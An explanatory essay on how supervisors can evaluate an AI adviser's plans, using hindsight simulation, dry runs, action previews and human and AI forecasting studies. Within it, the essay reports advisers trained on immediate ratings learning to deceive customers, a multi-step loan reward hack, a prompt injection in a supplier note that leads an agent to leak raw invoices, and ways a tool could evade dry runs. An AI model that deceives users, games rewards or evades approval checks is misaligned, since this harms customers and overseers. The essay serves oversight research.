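Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the three on offer has an 8K screen. The adviser falsely claims that one does, leaving the customer 95% sure of having found the cheapest suitable model. The foresight value is (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 1) = 0.90, so the customer may well rate the adviser highly. They then buy the television and end up with a payoff of −1. If the adviser had truthfully said that none qualified, the customer would have bought nothing and ended up with 0. On-the-spot ratings can therefore favour the lie even though it leaves the customer one point worse off.

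Now suppose a simulator supplies the outcome and is right about this television's screen 90% of the time. The lie has a hindsight value of (0.10 × 1) − (0.90 × 1) = −0.80, compared with 0 for the truth. Telling the truth scores better on average as long as the simulator is right more than half the time, because nothing the adviser says can change the simulator's accuracy.

Separating the simulator from the conversation stops the adviser from causing errors in the simulation, but the adviser can still learn to exploit mistakes the simulator would make anyway. If the simulator consistently describes one brand as having screens it doesn't have, training will favour advice that sends customers to that brand.

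The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the measured difference between two courses of action by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50, out of a possible total of 10. This bound assumes that the simulated steps are accurate, which is harder to achieve for a product launch than for a television.

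### What the training experiments found

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer chose between three options, each with eight features. The adviser could see a table of these features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It also judged the advice by comparing two conversations at a time and picking the one with better service. This produced 11,000 preference pairs for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

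The researchers trained the advisers on these preferences in two main ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a reward model to score new answers as the adviser writes them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the adviser to favour the preferred conversation in each pair, without using a reward model.

With on-the-spot feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. After PPO training on the shopping task, Llama-2-7B averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, which is worse for customers than buying nothing. When the judge gave feedback only after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. DPO training produced a utility of −0.51 with on-the-spot feedback and 0.18 with hindsight feedback. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course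 tasks.

A much weaker simulator, Llama-2-7B, worked almost as well as the larger model. PPO training with its simulated outcomes still reached a utility of 0.12. This supports the claim that the simulator can be imperfect, but only for a task in which it had to work out whether a product had a particular feature.

The effects of shopping training extended to other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 for avoiding or recognising made-up information. On-the-spot training lowered this to 0.43 and hindsight training raised it to 0.50. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, where a model has to recognise invented answers, on-the-spot training lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.50, while hindsight training left it almost unchanged at 0.58.

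### How people rated the two advisers

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to try the two shopping advisers, both based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Half used the adviser trained on immediate feedback and half used the one trained with hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

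People first rated the two advisers almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight feedback, so a developer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight adviser. After the outcomes, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for people who used the immediate-feedback adviser and 0.43 for those who used the hindsight adviser, and the regret rates, based on returns, were 64% and 23%.

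The experiment shows that seeing an outcome can correct a person's opinion of bad advice, but it doesn't show that people choose better when they see a simulated outcome first. Participants learned the result only after they decided. They also didn't help train the advisers, because Llama-3.1-70B supplied all the preferences.

To check that model against human judges, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to compare the advisers in each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's with 95% accuracy. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement on preferences, because a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of matching all ten.

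Hindsight also failed when the customer saw too little of the outcome. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and the other for $770, but the adviser trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so they had no reason to complain. On the researchers' scale, the purchase scored 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81. The customer would have had to see the results for the other dishwashers to discover the mistake.

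All three tasks were small, with a fixed list of options and a requirement that was easy to check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with several stages will need more adaptive simulations. Their definitions also hold the customer's preferences fixed, so they don't cover advice that changes what the customer wants.

The outcomes of business decisions also depend on luck. A simulated launch might fail in one run and succeed in the next, and a supervisor who saw only the failure could reject a good plan because of outcome bias. Training can average over thousands of runs, but a supervisor deciding on one launch would need to see how often it succeeded across many runs, which amounts to a probability forecast.

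### Overselling and multi-step reward hacking

Hindsight simulation reduced overselling in the shopping task. But in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, basing approval on a frozen model's decisions brought back multi-step hacking.

The two findings are compatible because simulation can correct a false belief about what will happen but not a bad measure of success. In the shop, the outcome measured what the customer wanted, and lying about a screen couldn't improve that outcome. In the loan experiment, using nationality raised the score, although the designers didn't want it used.

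The business adviser in the earlier example leaves returns out of its sales report. If the simulation shows the supervisor next year's sales as that report would count them, a product that most customers send back will look excellent. MONA removes the adviser's incentive to set up such a report, but it doesn't stop the adviser from overselling the product when it proposes the launch. A simulation that included returns could expose the overselling.

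Neither team tested the methods together. One possible combination would train the adviser with MONA and use simulation only to check claims about the current proposal. The supervisor might see simulated sales and returns, but would approve the launch only if they understood why it should lead to those results. This would limit the reward for a plan that scored well for reasons nobody could explain. The combination would work best when the advice leads directly to a result, as in a purchase, because the simulation wouldn't need to include the adviser's later actions.

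### Dry runs before an action

Simulation can also help a supervisor decide whether to permit an action. For software, this can be a dry run, in which a computer carries out the action in an isolated copy of the system and records what changes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a dry-run tool for AI agents that write code. The approver is another AI model, so the results show how much the evidence helps a capable judge, but not how people would use it.

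A command's effects can be hard to predict from its text. An agent might ask to run a project's "clean" command, which deletes temporary files in one project but the source code in another. Caper saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there without network access and gives the approver a short report of the effects. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

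Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request triggered a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approver saw the full conversation in every version:

| Evidence given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
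| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The same model wrote the predictions after reading the command and the files it referred to. They reduced harm about as much as the dry run did, as the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% was only four tasks. But the predictions left the approver too unsure to let harmless commands through, so a supervisor who relied on them would have avoided harm mainly by refusing most of the work.

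Better evidence didn't make up for a less capable approver. With observed effects, the share of safe twins that approver blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The timing of the evidence also mattered. YoloFS, another system, showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and relied on the agent to undo any damage, but harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%, but the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%.

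A dry run shows only what happens inside the copy during that run. A malicious tool could detect the test environment, wait until later to do harm, or spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't test any of these attacks. A supervisor also can't do a dry run of a price rise or a hiring decision, because no one can copy the customers or the staff.

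### Previews for human reviewers

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested, with human participants, a preview of what an agent's next action would do. The preview was based on a record of the agent's earlier steps, without running the action. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient and file name look fine, but the preview shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

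Eighty volunteers, split equally among four displays, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A full log of the agent's steps, shown with the user's original instructions, reduced this to 32.5%. A preview that presented the same facts as a combined consequence reduced it to 24.2%.

Compared with the log, the preview raised the catch rate from 67.5% to 75.8% and the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 14.2%. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the preview, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study therefore gives good reason to show reviewers the relevant history, but only weak evidence that also stating the consequence helps. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests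 with either display.

Every preview in this study was correct. In a separate test, the software that would produce the previews detected 89.2% of 120 violations. It detected 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when records were complete, and 63.8% when they were incomplete. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust a confident but wrong summary, and they propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries.

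A clearer display can also raise confidence without improving decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

### What-if models of a plan

When a dry run is impossible, a supervisor can simulate the people a plan would affect. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets policymakers change a plan, watch a crowd of simulated people respond, and compare the results of different choices. A language model plays each person.

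People find this kind of exploration useful. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents each supplied a recording of their own work. The researchers built a simulated version of each user and replayed part of the session with three different agents. Fifteen participants said they had learned something new about the agents, and 14 said the replays would help them decide how to use the agents. These answers don't show whether the replays led anyone to choose a better agent.

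A medical trial, CINDERELLA, addresses mistaken expectations more directly. Its protocol, *Evaluating the ability of an artificial-intelligence cloud-based platform designed to provide information*, describes an AI system that shows breast cancer patients a picture of how they might look after the surgery they choose. The trial randomly assigns patients to this system or to standard information, then compares what they expected with how they look after treatment. A similar trial for business advice would record what managers expect from a launch, with and without a simulation, and compare those expectations with actual sales.

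Simulated people can also make an unfair comparison look like a controlled experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that changing the option under test can change what sort of person the language model simulates. For example, if a supervisor tests two prices, the model might simulate richer customers at the higher one and make the price rise look harmless. Specifying the customers' relevant characteristics in advance reduces this problem. The supervisor can also check whether something the price shouldn't affect, such as the customers' ages, changes with the price. If it does, the supervisor is comparing different groups of people.

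Language models also tend to overestimate how much an intervention will change people's behaviour, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Some researchers therefore propose using simulations to rank options and then testing the best ones on real people. Even the ranking is less precise than it looks, and only comparisons with human data can show by how much. A firm with ten possible launch plans might use a simulation to pick three for a small trial, but it shouldn't use the simulated sales figures to decide whether any plan would cover its costs.

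## How well do people predict the results of plans without help?

An evaluation tool is worth using only if supervisors judge plans better with it than without it. Researchers test how well people do without help by asking them to judge plans, then carrying out the plans and comparing the judgments with the results.

### Ideas that looked good on paper

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the closest study to supervising an AI adviser. It tested 43 proposals for new ways of prompting language models, 24 written by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 by human experts. Expert reviewers had rated the ideas in an earlier study, before anyone carried them out. The team then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers scored the papers without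 knowing which ideas came from AI.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas were ahead, but with so few projects that difference could be chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse. It does show that reviewers had overrated them, because their scores fell significantly further on every measure. A supervisor who picked ideas by their initial ratings would have favoured the AI system without getting better results.

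The effectiveness scores are the easiest to interpret. For a finished paper, a 6 meant that the method noticeably beat existing ones on some tests, and a 3 meant that it was mostly no better. Reviewers expected the AI ideas to score a 6, but they scored about a 4.

Within each group, the ratings also did little to predict which ideas would score well later. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings on paper tracked the later scores perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. These figures are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, so even perfect foresight would not have produced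 a correlation of 1.

A weak correlation between ratings and results matters more when an adviser can produce many plans. If it writes ten, their ratings follow a bell curve, and the supervisor picks the highest-rated one, that plan will look about 1.54 standard deviations better than the average plan. With a correlation of 0.17, its result will on average be only 0.17 × 1.54 = 0.26 standard deviations better, compared with 0.77 if the correlation were 0.5. The gap between the chosen plan's rating and its result widens as the adviser writes more plans.

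Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed the method would work and rated it on that basis. One admitted the result was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers nearly always considered the results, and they also noticed faults that earlier reviewers had missed, such as high computing costs and comparisons with only the weakest rival methods. A careful supervisor could have caught some of the faults in advance, such as one AI proposal's reliance on a dataset that didn't exist.

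The people who carried out the ideas changed about three details of each on average, but not the core method. In six AI projects, they used automatic scoring instead of a planned study with human raters, which saved money but removed something reviewers might have liked. Leaving out all six projects didn't change the conclusions. But the ideas were all about prompting, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of plans.

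### Forecasts of experiments on people

Policy experiments offer a larger test, because they measure what a plan caused rather than how reviewers felt about it. Many of them study nudges, which are small changes to how people receive a choice or a reminder. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed five sets of forecasts by 640 professionals. Four of them compare directly:

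| Forecasters | What they predicted | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies | Extra gym visits per week from an exercise programme | 2.5 | About 0.17 |
| 24 professors and graduate students | Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 237 behavioural scientists | Percentage-point rise in a behaviour after a nudge | 5.0 | 1.6 |
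| 76 psychologists | Chance that a published psychology result would replicate | 54% | 32% |

In the first three cases, someone who predicted no effect every time would have made significantly smaller errors than the professionals. This held even in the flu experiment, where all 22 messages raised vaccination rates. The psychologists did worse than someone who gave every study a 50% chance of replicating.

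The errors in the gym and flu studies had different causes. The average squared error of a set of forecasts is roughly the square of their average error plus the square of their spread. In the gym study, the first term, which reflects shared optimism, accounts for about nine-tenths of the total (2.32² = 5.4 out of 6.0), so averaging the forecasts would hardly have helped. In the flu study, it accounts for only about a tenth (2.41² = 5.8 out of 64.2). Most of the error came from wide disagreement among forecasters, and averaging removes much of that error.

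The fifth set of forecasts came from an experiment in which people earned points by pressing two keys for ten minutes. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic economists to predict how hard people would work under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. But the economists had seen the results for three other payment levels, and Bowen found that drawing straight lines between those three results predicted the rest about as well. The economists expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25.

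In *Forecasting Social Science*, the broadest study here, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts from a website where researchers collect predictions before announcing their findings. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated effects, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in a project's field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor reason to trust their verdict.

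Lay people can do much worse than experts. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, compared how well 127 economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an education-policy experiment, and the households were far less accurate. Decision-makers aren't necessarily the best informed. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, found that policymakers expected better results from development programmes than researchers and practitioners did, and were more certain of their predictions, although they said they knew the programmes less well.

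People can make poor predictions even about their own business. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, paid more than 6,000 American firms for accurate predictions of their own sales. The forecasts were still poor and biased, and firms were overconfident in them, especially small firms. A manager who has to approve a launch based on a sales forecast may start with a bad idea of what sales would be without the launch.

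### Choosing the best plan and predicting its effect

A supervisor can overestimate the effect of every plan and still choose the best one. Suppose they expect three launches to raise sales by 30%, 20% and 10%, and the actual increases are 6%, 4% and 2%. The average squared error of these forecasts is 16 times that of predicting no effect (299 against 19). But the supervisor has ranked the launches correctly, while the prediction of no effect doesn't rank them at all. Bowen's comparison measures the size of errors, so it can't show whether the professionals ranked the options well.

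The exaggeration does no harm if the supervisor only has to pick one launch, but it misleads them when they have to decide whether a launch is worth doing at all. If each launch needs a 5% increase to cover its costs, the supervisor will approve all three, and two will lose money.

In training, a supervisor who only says which of two plans is better only has to rank them correctly. MONA adds the supervisor's estimate of future benefits to an immediate reward, so the size of the estimate also matters. Suppose one action earns 2 now and 1 later, while another earns nothing now and 2 later. The first is better, with a total of 3 rather than 2. But a supervisor who overestimates future benefits fivefold will give the first action 7 and the second 10, which trains the AI to choose the second.

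People don't always rank plans well. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports on 54 four-week exercise programmes tested at once on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. This is the gym experiment in Bowen's analysis. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

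DellaVigna and Vivalt's more encouraging result comes from projects that differed far more from one another. It may be easier to tell a strong policy from a weak one than to choose among dozens of variations on a gym reminder. If an AI adviser refined one plan into many similar versions, its supervisor would face the harder task. Expertise may not help much, since DellaVigna and Pope found that experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of effects but not at ranking them.

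Showing the supervisor all the options together can also make their predictions less accurate. Imas, Jung and colleagues found that people predict much larger changes in behaviour when they consider several options side by side than when they consider one alone (*The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy*). For example, a manager comparing three wages thinks about the differences between them, but a new employee sees only the wage on offer, so the manager will tend to overestimate how much a higher wage would change the employee's behaviour.

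Even a real trial exaggerates the value of the winner, because the option that comes top in a large experiment has usually had some luck as well as merit. This problem is called the winner's curse. Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, recommend reducing the winner's measured effect before relying on it. For forecasts, the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied, similarly recommends averaging several people's predictions, pulling the result towards a realistic benchmark, and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

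For the nudges in Bowen's table, the average result was about a third of the average forecast, so a supervisor might cut a new forecast of 6 percentage points to about 2. But the right correction varies, since forecasts were about twice the actual result for the flu messages and 15 times the actual result for the gym programmes. To choose a correction, the supervisor needs to know the results of similar plans.

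### How often product ideas work

Software companies have unusually good data on how well people predict results, because they can show a new feature to a random half of their users and compare the halves within weeks. Dmitriev (2016), in a presentation on Microsoft's experiments, reported that a third of ideas significantly improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no detectable difference and a third made it worse. The teams had built these features because they expected them to help.

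Success rates elsewhere are lower. *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth*, published by the testing software company GrowthBook, gives 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing and 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. Ronny Kohavi, who founded Microsoft's experimentation team and later worked at Airbnb, told AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club* that 20 of 250 ideas (8%) for improving Airbnb's search had a positive effect. GrowthBook also estimates that when only a tenth of tests succeed, 22% of the apparent winners have no real benefit.

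These figures don't measure individual predictions, since a team might test an idea it considers a long shot. Teams working on mature products have probably also made the easy improvements already. Still, a supervisor can use the figures as a starting estimate. If an adviser promises that a change to a search page will increase sales, the supervisor should first assume that it probably won't, then ask how this proposal differs from the nine in ten that failed.

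### The planning fallacy and reference-class forecasting

People are also too optimistic about how long plans take, even when they know that similar plans ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In the best-known demonstration, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days on average.

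Part of the explanation is that small risks compound across the steps of a plan. Suppose a launch has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time. If delays are independent, the chance that all ten finish on time is only 35% (0.9 to the power 10). Someone who imagines the plan step by step sees that each step will probably go well and concludes that the whole plan probably will too.

Kahneman's own experience suggested a remedy, which is to ask how similar projects turned out. He was part of a team in Israel that estimated it would need about two years to write a school textbook, but the book took eight. After the team made its estimate, he asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague, who had just given an optimistic estimate himself, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

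Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for answering that question. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects and uses the distribution of their results to adjust the estimate for the new one. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, supplied much of the data. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and his colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Actual costs exceeded the estimates by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

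Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Its guidance told planners to add 40% to a rail project's estimated cost if they could accept a 50% chance of going over budget, and 57% if they would accept only a 20% chance.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, argue that Flyvbjerg measured overruns from early budgets, and that much of the increase came from later changes to the projects' scope. Flyvbjerg replies that the early budget is the right starting point because politicians approve projects based on it. This is a good reply for a supervisor, who also has to decide using the early figure. But if the project changed, a better forecast of the original one wouldn't have prevented the overrun.

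Flyvbjerg also argues that promoters often deliberately lower their estimates to win approval. The correction still works if past promoters did the same, but a promoter who knows about the 57% correction can lower the estimate further. An AI adviser trained on approval could learn to lower its estimates this way without anyone intending it.

Choosing the reference class takes judgement as well. A new electric delivery van might belong with vans, electric vehicles or the firm's previous launches, and each group could give a different answer. Adding the same percentage to every project in a class also leaves their ranking unchanged, so the method can correct a supervisor's overly optimistic estimates but can't show which of two railways is the better one to build.

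### What skilled forecasters do better

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance on average, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained events with one big theory.

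Tetlock's later work showed that some people forecast well consistently. From 2011 to 2015 he helped lead the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) found that short training in probability, working in teams, and putting the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. The top forecasters tended to start from how often similar events had happened, break questions into parts, and make frequent, small revisions to their estimates.

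A supervisor can copy these habits, but their question is harder. Forecasting tournaments usually ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and the answer eventually becomes known. A supervisor has to predict what will happen if they approve a plan and what will happen if they don't, and they will see only one of those outcomes. If they reject a good plan, they may never learn that it was a mistake.

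### Which plans people can predict

One of the clearest differences between these cases is how far ahead people were predicting. Most Good Judgment questions resolved within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. A person's forecast of next month's sales therefore deserves more trust than their forecast of sales in 2031.

Past results help people predict a plan's outcome if conditions stay similar. The economists in the key-pressing experiment had three results for the same task, and a straight line through those results predicted almost as well as they did. A supervisor approving a supply contract renewal has the same advantage, because last year's deliveries are a good guide to this year's. The research ideas in Si and colleagues' study had to be new, so no earlier attempts could show how often such ideas worked. An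 AI adviser might be most useful for new ideas like these, so its most valuable proposals may be the hardest for its supervisor to judge.

Fast feedback helps people learn which of their hunches to trust, but only when the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly. Weather forecasters get an answer every day and have become well calibrated, so it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Software teams get quick results too, but most of their ideas still fail, probably because each new feature is a different problem. They benefit from speed because they can run a test instead of relying on their judgement.

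The results of a plan are harder to predict when they depend on how other people respond. Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrated on the gym programmes and forgot about the work schedules, moods and weather that also affect whether someone exercises. Competitors make prediction even harder because they react to the plan itself. A firm can estimate from past sales how many more customers a 10% price cut would bring, but if its main rival cuts prices the next day, those sales are no longer much use for predicting the result.

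## Can AI forecasts tell a supervisor what a plan will lead to?

The best AI forecasting systems now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters, and they answer in minutes. A supervisor needs a slightly different forecast, one that compares what will happen if they approve a plan with what will happen if they don't. Researchers have tested AI much less on this kind of forecast.

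### From a question to a probability

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through a series of steps. Before it starts, the supervisor has to write a question with a definite answer. "Will the launch succeed?" is too vague, but anyone can check the answer to "Will we sell 10,000 units by 31 December, not counting returns?" Excluding returns prevents a product from counting as a success if most customers send it back.

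The program then searches for information. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a trial of a system made by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The question was whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three copies of the model to research different parts of the question. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with one of the best forecasting records) gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. The three answers are close, but nobody will know whether they are right until 2040.

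*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models news articles improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. When forecasts got worse, models had given too much weight to rumours and recent events, or had strayed from the question's definitions.

Next, the model estimates a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. The model must first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could be yes. The instructions also state that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

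An AI model can find different pages each time it researches the same question and reach a different answer, so one run isn't enough. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) has several agents research the question independently. Another model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, for example by checking how often similar events have happened. Simpler systems take the median of several runs. If five runs give 55%, 60%, 62%, 65% and 90%, the median is 62%, so the one extreme answer has little effect.

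The last step corrects the forecast using the system's past errors. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into a corrected probability p′ with the formula

ln[p′ ÷ (1 − p′)] = a × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + b

where developers choose a and b to fit earlier forecasts and their results. Suppose events that the system gave a 70% chance have happened about 78% of the time. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the formula turns 70% into 78%.

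*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, estimates that a good program around the model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Prize-winning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. This correlation doesn't show that the extra calls helped, because people who spent more on each question may also have built better bots in other ways.

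### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and what happened:

(p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a launch an 80% chance of success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they believe p and state q, their expected score is

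p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 90%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Reporting 70% is therefore best for a forecaster whose only aim is a low score, but an adviser may also aim to get its plan approved.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a supervisor choose. Suppose 10 of 100 product ideas will succeed. A forecaster who gives every idea a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but the supervisor can't tell from these forecasts which ideas to try. A second forecaster gives 20 ideas a 40% chance, and 8 succeed. The other 80 get a 2.5% chance, and 2 succeed. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.068, and the supervisor can avoid most of the failures by trying only the first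 20 ideas.

### How AI compares with skilled forecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that takes some questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on it, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top one, from Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

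The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, while they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but its objection is fair.

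AI systems can also copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every entrant on ForecastBench with the market prices it was given. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than those prices, and none had clearly beaten them once the analysis allowed for the number of entrants tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A firm's own product launch has no market price to copy, so a high rank on market questions may overstate how much a system could help its supervisor.

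Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of the best bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---:|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
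| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even closer result for the summer, although four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. The ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08, so a supervisor would do better to combine a few good forecasters than to average many weak ones.

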